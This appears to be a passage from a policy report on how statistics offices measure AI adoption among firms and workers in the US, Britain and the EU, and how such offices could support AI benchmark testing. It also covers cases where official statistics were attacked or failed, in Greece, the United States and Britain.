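Real American employment is almost as concentrated. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. The table shows results from four kinds of count in late 2025 and early 2026, mostly taken from Allen's comparison.

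| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Somebody at the firm | Firms that use AI | 18 |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Somebody at the firm | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78 |

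Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are most likely the main cause of the spread. Weighting appears to explain less of it. In the second row, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting the bureau's own answers by employment raises the rate by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between the first row and the last. Most of that gap must come from differences in the two surveys' questions and respondents.

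Executives may know more about their firms than whoever answers the bureau's survey. In the BTOS, 10–11% of respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and the bureau includes them when it calculates the share of firms that do. In health care, 27.6% answered yes and 63.0% no in the last round before the October change. Counting only these answers would raise the rate to 30.5%. But executives have a motive to exaggerate, because investors and boards want to hear about AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

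The workers' answers suggest that the bureau's figure is too low for some purposes. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their job but only 32% work for firms that report using it, at least 9% of workers must be using it in firms that said no or didn't know. Some workers use AI without telling their managers. The comparison is rough because the BTOS leaves out government, so the two surveys don't cover quite the same people.

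The effect of wording is clearest in a comparison of America with Europe. Brookings' *Mind the gap* summarises a paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), who found that 43% of American workers used AI for their job, against 32% of European workers. Yet official surveys of firms seemed to show European businesses ahead.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by the same researchers, attributes this mainly to the old American question. The European Union's survey counts AI used for any business purpose. Only about 21% of the firms that use AI there use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales, the most common purpose. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applying that relationship to the American production figure of 7% in early 2025 gave a projected 34%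 for any purpose.

The bureau then broadened its question and got 17%, half the projection. By then the production figure had risen to 10%, which by the same projection would imply 45%. The researchers call the contrast between firms and workers "mostly illusory", but that is too strong when so much of the projected use did not appear. They suggest that listing technologies may explain some of the remaining gap, because a manager who answers no to a general question about AI may still tick "speech recognition" on a list. Two longer sets of AI questions in the BTOS found higher rates than the single question. Allen adds that firms may still think the bureau wants to hear only about substantial use.

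### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts AI use with a list of AI technologies. In *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), it reports that the share of businesses with 10 or more employees using at least one AI technology rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. The ONS leaves out smaller businesses because each of their responses carries a large weight, so a few can distort the total. It also leaves out several industries, including farming, energy, public services and finance.

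| Office | Firms in the headline figure | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Employers of any size, most industries | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 25% (autumn 2026) |
| ONS | 10 or more employees, without finance and some other industries | At least one technology on a list | 35% (June 2026) |
| Eurostat, the EU's statistics office | 10 or more employees, survey run in 32 countries | At least one of eight technologies, any purpose | about 20% (2025) |

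The Eurostat figure is an estimate, from the EU's production rate of about 4% and the fivefold relationship.

These numbers don't show that AI use is more common among British firms than American ones. Leaving small firms out of the American figure would hardly change it, because 22–24% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in the autumn. But the British list reminds people of particular tools, and the workers' survey found lower use in Britain, at about 36% of workers against 43% in the United States. The British figure also leaves out some industries, including finance, which is among the heaviest users in the United States. Including finance would probably raise the British figure slightly.

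The ONS survey received answers from 38,637 businesses, a response rate of 26.7%, more than twice the Census Bureau's. It also asks how deeply firms use AI. A yes-or-no question would count a firm where one person tries a free chatbot the same as a firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents. Only 10% of AI-using businesses with 10 or more employees described their use as extensive, and the average number of technologies per AI-using business had risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. But a count of technologies is a crude measure of depth, because a firm might replace three older tools with one capable agent. The ONS plans to look at such "agentic workflows".

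### Demands for data on AI and jobs

Politicians mostly want to know what AI does to jobs. In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". In spring 2026 nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the BLS, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to press for better data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes the letter and the three surveys named in it.

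The foundation proposes adding three short questions to the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate: whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then use the same survey to compare the later hours and earnings of users and non-users. AI questions could also be added to a study that will follow a group of young Americans for decades from 2027. Its designers are already testing the questionnaire, so the questions have to go in soon if researchers are to see how AI affects a whole career.

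The senators' third idea was to have employers report in the monthly survey of job openings how many hires and layoffs were related to AI. Goldschlag supports such questions for the next few years because they might produce job counts, whereas the BTOS shows only whether a firm's employment went up or down. The foundation would give them low priority. Only 7,000–8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and longer forms could lead some of them to stop responding. The foundation is probably right about detailed questions, but a single question on whether the firm uses AI would add little work and let the BLS compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't.

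A further problem with asking managers to attribute job losses to AI is that firms often reorganise when they adopt it, and after a few years nobody can say which change caused the losses. Managers may also prefer to blame a new technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

The Census Bureau has done the most to meet the general demand for data on AI use. Its second AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, asked about 15 business functions and about changes to workers' tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of the firms used AI only to help with existing tasks, and that 71% of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Goldschlag reported that more than 95% of firms saw no effect on their employment. British answers were similar. Among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 6% reported fewer staff as a result and 1% reported more.

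In September 2026 the Census Bureau invited comments on further AI questions, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). It also planned to ask about AI spending in its yearly survey of business finances, but proposed to drop software from the same form. The Foundation for American Innovation objected to dropping software in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*. Without the software figure, it would be harder to tell whether firms were spending more in total or just relabelling old purchases as AI.

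The BLS has less data on AI. In mid-2026 its household survey still had no questions about AI, so researchers had to infer the effects from job titles. They estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then check whether employment has fallen in the exposed ones. Some of these studies find a decline, while others find very little.

### What statistics offices could add to evaluation

Counting AI users is different from testing a model, but statistics offices have three skills that most testers lack. They can draw fair samples, sort work into consistent categories, and persuade firms to hand over confidential records.

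Standard occupation codes let evaluators connect results from different sources. If a benchmark's questions and a company's usage records carry the same codes, an evaluator can see which common jobs the benchmark leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI have already sorted conversations into work tasks, and an early Anthropic study found AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. Each company sorted its own data, and its results describe only its own customers.

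The weakest data are on employment. The household survey covers about 60,000 homes, too few to track a group as small as programmers aged 22 to 25. Employers already report nearly every worker's pay to state unemployment insurance offices each quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Washington State has begun to require it. The records belong to the states, so Congress would have to require the others to collect occupations or pay them to do it. A draft from the House Appropriations Committee recommends common standards for the records, which would be a useful start. Federal statisticians could instead use the occupations people write on their tax returns. A 2024 project made good progress in coding these, so the main obstacles are getting permission to use the data and the work of linking them.

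**Usage data from AI companies.** Surveys depend on what people know and remember, but AI companies have records of which businesses pay them and how much each one uses their models. Goldschlag proposes that they share this information with statistics offices under strict confidentiality. The Census Bureau would match each customer to its register of businesses, as it already does with companies that hold patents, and publish only totals. It could then show how employment changed at heavy users compared with similar firms. Most of what this requires already exists. In the presentation *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin, a senior Census official, points to mature databases that follow firms and link them to their workers.

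The match would also test the bureau's own question. If 30% of the firms that had paid for AI in the past two weeks reported no use in the BTOS, that would show roughly how much use the survey misses. It would do more to settle the argument about wording than another comparison with Europe.

Goldschlag gives no example of such an agreement already in operation. Private substitutes exist, but their results show why a representative sample matters. Ramp, which manages business expenses, reported that 48% of its customers paid for AI in February 2026, when the BTOS rate was about 18%. Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and some people use AI without paying for it. The ONS found that free software was among the most common routes to AI in manufacturing and retail. A statistics office would therefore also need records from free services, which rarely show where a person works.

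The companies would also have to count usage in the same way, because one company's count of messages can't be added to another's count of whole conversations. Goldschlag and the foundation both want common definitions, and the foundation suggests that a planned research hub at the Labor Department could help companies agree on them. Sharing would probably remain voluntary at first. A company might agree more readily to share data with a statistics office than with a regulator, because the office may use the data only for statistics. That restriction is only as reliable as the office's protection from political pressure. The bureau would also need staff who understand what the usage records mean, and some rules on sharing data between agencies would have to change.

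The most valuable contribution statistics offices could make to AI testing is a random sample of the tasks people do at work. Testers who follow NIST's statistical guidance have to imagine a wider population of questions that each benchmark represents, but a statistics office could sample from a real population of tasks. It would select workers at random, ask what they did in a given week and how long it took, and collect some of the tasks for testers to turn into test items.

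Suppose bookkeepers spend 60% of their time matching invoices, 30% answering suppliers and 10% preparing tax forms, and a model succeeds at 90%, 70% and 20% of these tasks respectively. Weighted by time, its success rate is 54 + 21 + 2 = 77%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each task would give 60%. An employer would want the first figure, but would also want to know that the model fails at most tax forms.

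The closest attempts are only surveys of how AI is used. In the Census supplement, 85% of the firms whose workers use generative AI reported using it for writing or editing, and 47% for analysing documents. Such answers could provide weights for existing benchmarks at almost no cost. But they cover tasks people already give to AI, so they provide little information about work that current models can't do and future ones might.

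Collecting the tasks would be much harder. A law firm can't easily hand over a client's contract, and if only 10% of firms answer a short questionnaire, even fewer would send in their files. The rules that protect respondents would also make it difficult to send real documents to a developer's servers, where the strongest closed models run. Experts could write fictional versions that are just as difficult but contain nothing confidential. If each took five hours at $100 an hour, 2,000 tasks would cost $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation, and interviewing workers and grading answers would add to that. Statistics offices have interviewers and samples but no staff who can run frontier agents or judge their work, so they would have to work with a body such as CAISI or AISI. The ONS is due to decide on its priorities for measuring AI by March 2027, and a small joint trial on one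 occupation would fit among them.

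## When official statistics are attacked or fail

AI companies would share their usage records with a statistics office more readily if they trusted it to resist political pressure. Two heads of such offices have been punished for publishing unwelcome figures. Greek prosecutors pursued Andreas Georgiou for years over a budget deficit figure, and President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer over a jobs report. Official statistics can also fail without political interference. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped publishing the results of its main labour market survey in October 2023 because they had become too unreliable.

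### Greece: an accepted figure and a criminal conviction

In spring 2009 the Greek government told Eurostat that it expected a budget deficit of 3.7% of gross domestic product (GDP) that year. A new government raised the figure to 12.5% in October and to 13.6% the following April. In May 2010 Greece accepted an international bailout. As a supporter recounts in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), the creditors wanted accurate statistics, and Georgiou, a statistics expert from the International Monetary Fund, became president of ELSTAT, Greece's newly independent statistics office, that August.

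In November 2010 Georgiou sent Eurostat revised figures for 2006 to 2009, with a deficit of 15.4% for 2009. Part of the increase came from an EU accounting rule under which a state-owned company counts as part of government if its sales cover less than half its costs. For example, if a state railway costs €1 billion a year to run, earns €300 million from passengers and borrows the rest, the rule adds the €700 million it borrows to the government's deficit. The loan would be left out if statisticians treated the railway as an ordinary company. Eurostat accepted the new figures without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data.

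From September 2011 Georgiou faced repeated investigations and trials in Greece, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. The most serious charge, which carried a possible life sentence, was that he had deliberately inflated the deficit and cost the country €171 billion. The dates are strong evidence against it, because Greece had agreed to the bailout three months before he took office, when the published deficit was already 13.6%. Greek judges dropped the charge more than once and others revived it, until the case ended in 2019.

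Prosecutors succeeded on a lesser charge, accusing Georgiou of breach of duty for not asking ELSTAT's board to approve the revised figures before he sent them to Eurostat. The economist Xafa (2023) points out in *A black spot in the Greek judiciary* that one court unanimously acquitted him. But in 2017 an appeals court convicted him and imposed a two-year suspended sentence, which the Greek Supreme Court upheld.

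A board can usefully examine a statistics office's methods, but if it votes on the results, its members can reject a deficit figure because they dislike it. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of the office "sole responsibility" for compiling and publishing figures, according to Xafa in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*.

In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial, because the Greek Supreme Court had not explained why it refused to ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the code. Only a Greek court could overturn Georgiou's conviction, so Xafa is wrong to write that the ruling acquitted him.

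The Greek government withdrew its challenge to the ruling in July 2023. Two months earlier, the Greek Supreme Court had annulled a separate decision against Georgiou for "simple slander", which Amstat News explains can mean making true statements that damage someone's reputation. The conviction for breach of duty was harder to remove. Xafa described it as still standing in May 2024, and the supporter's article of October 2025 still credited the Strasbourg court with vindicating him.

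The deficit figure stood despite all this, but other statisticians could see that publishing it had led to a prosecution. According to Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's board warned in 2018 that the prosecution was undermining the production of current Greek statistics.

### The United States: large revisions and a dismissal

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate of new jobs from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. Together, these revisions lowered reported employment by 258,000, according to the release quoted in Calculated Risk's *July Employment Report* (2025). President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner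 Erika McEntarfer*. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

Revisions are a normal part of the survey, which covers almost 120,000 businesses and public employers, because the bureau publishes its first estimate before many of them have replied. In 2024 an average of 60.4% of participating employers replied in time for the first estimate, 89% for the second and 90.9% for the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. In 2012 the rate for the first estimate was 73.1%, according to BLS's *Revisions to jobs numbers*.

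Until the late replies arrive, the bureau generally assumes that those employers resemble the ones that have answered. Suppose 600 of 1,000 equally large employers reply on time, and their employment has grown by 0.10%. In an economy with 160 million jobs, the first estimate is a gain of 160,000. Another 290 employers then report a fall of 0.05%. The new average is

(600 × 0.10 − 290 × 0.05) / 890 = 0.051%

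or about 82,000 jobs. The estimate has halved, although nobody made a mistake. The revision that cost McEntarfer her job was about 0.16% of total employment.

Random sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Edgeworth Economics' *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report* gives a 95% interval for July that runs from a loss of 89,500 jobs to a gain of 235,500, so the first estimate could not show whether employment had grown. Seasonal adjustment, which removes regular patterns such as summer hiring, also contributed to the May and June revisions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025). BLS could avoid most monthly revisions by waiting for the late replies, but it explains on its website that users want the earliest possible look at the labour market.

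Once a year the bureau also checks the survey against state unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every worker. The survey misses job losses at firms that close and job gains at firms too new to be in the sample. *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026) reports that the check lowered the survey's job count by 598,000 for the year to March 2024 and by 898,000 for the following year, but by only 79,000 in the preliminary figure for the year to March 2026.

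The monthly figures had therefore been too high for two years, which is a real weakness but poor evidence of political bias. In August 2024, eleven weeks before the presidential election, the bureau under McEntarfer had announced a preliminary downward revision of 818,000 jobs, which embarrassed the president who had appointed her.

The commissioner serves a four-year term and needs Senate confirmation (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency*, 2026), but the law allows a president to remove the commissioner early. The bureau's career staff were a better protection. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026) reports testimony that the commissioner is the bureau's only political appointee and that career staff approve any change to data or methods.

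William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for the next year. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026, and he took office four days later, according to BLS's *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026). Senators voted on dozens of nominees together, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of their opinion of him.

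Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data since the dismissal. The bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures, including job losses in some months. A few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it announced its largest downward revisions since August 2025.

Shortages of money and staff did more visible damage. The bureau lost many experienced people in 2025, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It reduced the sample for consumer prices and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 prevented it from publishing an unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist, expects whistleblowers to expose any meddling. She thinks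 lost trust and withheld resources may do more harm.

Staff may also lose some of their job protection. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees into a category that makes them easier to dismiss. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, told Reuters she feared statisticians would be among them.

### Britain: a survey that lost its respondents

The Labour Force Survey supplies Britain's employment and unemployment rates. Interviewers contact each household five times at three-month intervals. More than eight in ten selected households took part in the early 1990s, but fewer than six in ten did by 2019, according to *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, by the Labour MP Curtis (2026). The pandemic stopped home visits, and people are less likely to answer a telephone call. By 2021 about 30% responded at the first interview. The response rate for the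 whole survey, which also falls when households drop out between interviews, went from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*.

A smaller sample increases random error. The number of responses fell from about 84,000 in late 2019 to 44,000 in the summer of 2023, which would widen a typical margin of error by nearly 40%. Non-response can also cause bias. Suppose 75% of adults have jobs, and 13.0% of working people answer the survey but 13.5% of everyone else. The estimated employment rate is

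(0.75 × 13.0) / (0.75 × 13.0 + 0.25 × 13.5) = 74.3%

which is 0.7 points too low. If the response rates were 60.0% and 60.5%, the same half-point gap would cause an error of less than 0.2 points. Low response therefore makes a survey much more sensitive to small differences in who answers. Contacting more households at the same response rates would reduce the random error but leave the bias.

ONS weights the answers by characteristics such as age, sex, location and housing tenure, but as in the Census Bureau's survey of firms, weighting can't remove all the bias. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes an ONS study that linked the survey to payroll tax records to look for remaining bias. Using the tax records in the weighting raised the estimated employment rate at the beginning of 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, equivalent to roughly a third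 of a million people.

The bias also changed direction, according to ONS, as the sample appeared to contain too many employees at the height of the pandemic and too few afterwards. The published figures therefore probably understated the recovery in employment and overstated the rise in the number of people neither working nor looking for work. Reweighting had much less effect on the unemployment figures. The method is experimental, and ONS has not revised its official figures.

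ONS suspended the survey's estimates from October 2023 to February 2024. In *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (Devereux, 2025), the former senior civil servant traced the failure to a series of budget decisions. By his account, ONS spent less than its budget in 2021–22. To avoid doing so again, managers let some parts of the office exceed their allocations the next year, and those parts spent too much. Managers then cut budgets across the office, including those of household surveys that had not overspent. Short of interviewers, ONS ended the enlarged sample it had introduced during the pandemic, and the survey failed almost immediately.

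Devereux blamed most of the problems with core economic statistics on ONS itself. Its leaders were interested in new methods and flagship projects, and neglected routine production. One such project was a £178 million service for linking government data, which few government analysts outside ONS used. Many staff thought the latest budget round had produced something close to "equal shares of misery" instead of clear priorities. Some senior people dismissed colleagues who raised warnings as lacking accountability. Bad management explains why the British survey failed when it did, though not the whole decline in response rates, which have fallen in many countries.

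*Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* (McKeown and Woolford, 2026) describes how ONS brought back home visits and the larger sample, paid respondents more and recruited interviewers. By early 2026 the survey had 80,078 responses, including some answers carried forward from earlier interviews. This was about 5% fewer than in late 2019. ONS had reached this total partly by selecting more households, though, and the response rate was still below its pre-pandemic level. According to ONS, margins of error had returned to normal for employment but not for unemployment.

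The recovery is fragile. In May 2026 ONS assigned too few telephone interviewers to the survey, which affected responses for more than five weeks. Its statisticians simulated the loss 10,000 times on each of three earlier periods and found that it rarely moved the main rates by more than 0.1 percentage points. In November the official three-month unemployment rate fell to 4.6%, but over the same three months the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000. These sources measure different things, so their figures can legitimately differ, but users have reason to be wary. In September, about half of the 18 economists who answered the CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* had low or very low confidence in the labour market figures.

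ONS is building an online-first replacement for the Labour Force Survey, which failed its first readiness check in July 2026. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) says another full check is due in July 2027 and the main figures could switch to the new survey that November. Until the switch, ONS has to run two very large surveys at once, which has contributed to the interviewer shortage.

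### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | Greece | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed release dates | Not central to the case | Held in August 2025, failed during the shutdown | ONS withdrew results before their scheduled release |
| Published methods and revisions | Eurostat could check the figures | Outsiders could explain the revisions | Users could see the survey's quality falling |
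| Protected term of office | Georgiou served his term but prosecutors pursued him | Failed | Not tested |
| Outside regulator | Did not protect Georgiou | No equivalent of Britain's regulator | Did not prevent the failure |
| International checks | Eurostat protected the figures | No equivalent of Eurostat's checks | Eurostat's checks ended after Britain left the EU |

The BLS published its weak numbers on time in 2025 and again on the day of Matsumoto's confirmation. But in October 2023 ONS withheld survey results that were scheduled for release, as the Economics Observatory's *Labour market statistics* recounts. ONS was right, because publishing bad data would have misled people. A good rule would let statisticians withhold a figure if they gave their reasons, but would not let ministers do so.

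Published methods helped economists defend the American figures by showing where the revisions came from, but they did not stop the president from dismissing McEntarfer. She did not get her job back, unlike the head of the National Bureau of Standards in the AD-X2 dispute. A four-year term gives an official little protection unless the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. Georgiou's case shows that officials also need protection from prosecution for honest professional decisions, including after they leave office.

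Britain's statistics regulator is not fully separate from ONS, because both come under the board of the UK Statistics Authority. Devereux thought the board could have intervened earlier and more strongly. The regulator can remove a figure's accreditation, a mark of quality, but it can't hire interviewers. In 2026 it changed the survey's accreditation from "suspended" to "cancelled". According to *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, it did so because ONS was not seeking to regain accreditation and wanted to concentrate on the replacement survey. Users could easily mistake the change for a new decline in quality.

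Independent records were the most useful check in both the American and British cases. Unemployment insurance records exposed errors in the American jobs survey, and payroll tax records did the same in Britain. Independent records also make fraud harder, because anyone who wanted to falsify the American survey for long would have to alter the insurance records of 50 states as well.

In AI testing, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks already covers documented methods, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed outside checks on the NSA's classified measurements.

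The Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) proposes that the government set priorities for official statistics openly, for example in an annual letter, while ONS keeps full control of its methods and publication. The same division would suit CAISI. Under it, the White House could ask CAISI to test Chinese models, but ordering it to stop publishing, as officials reportedly did in June 2026, would break a written rule.
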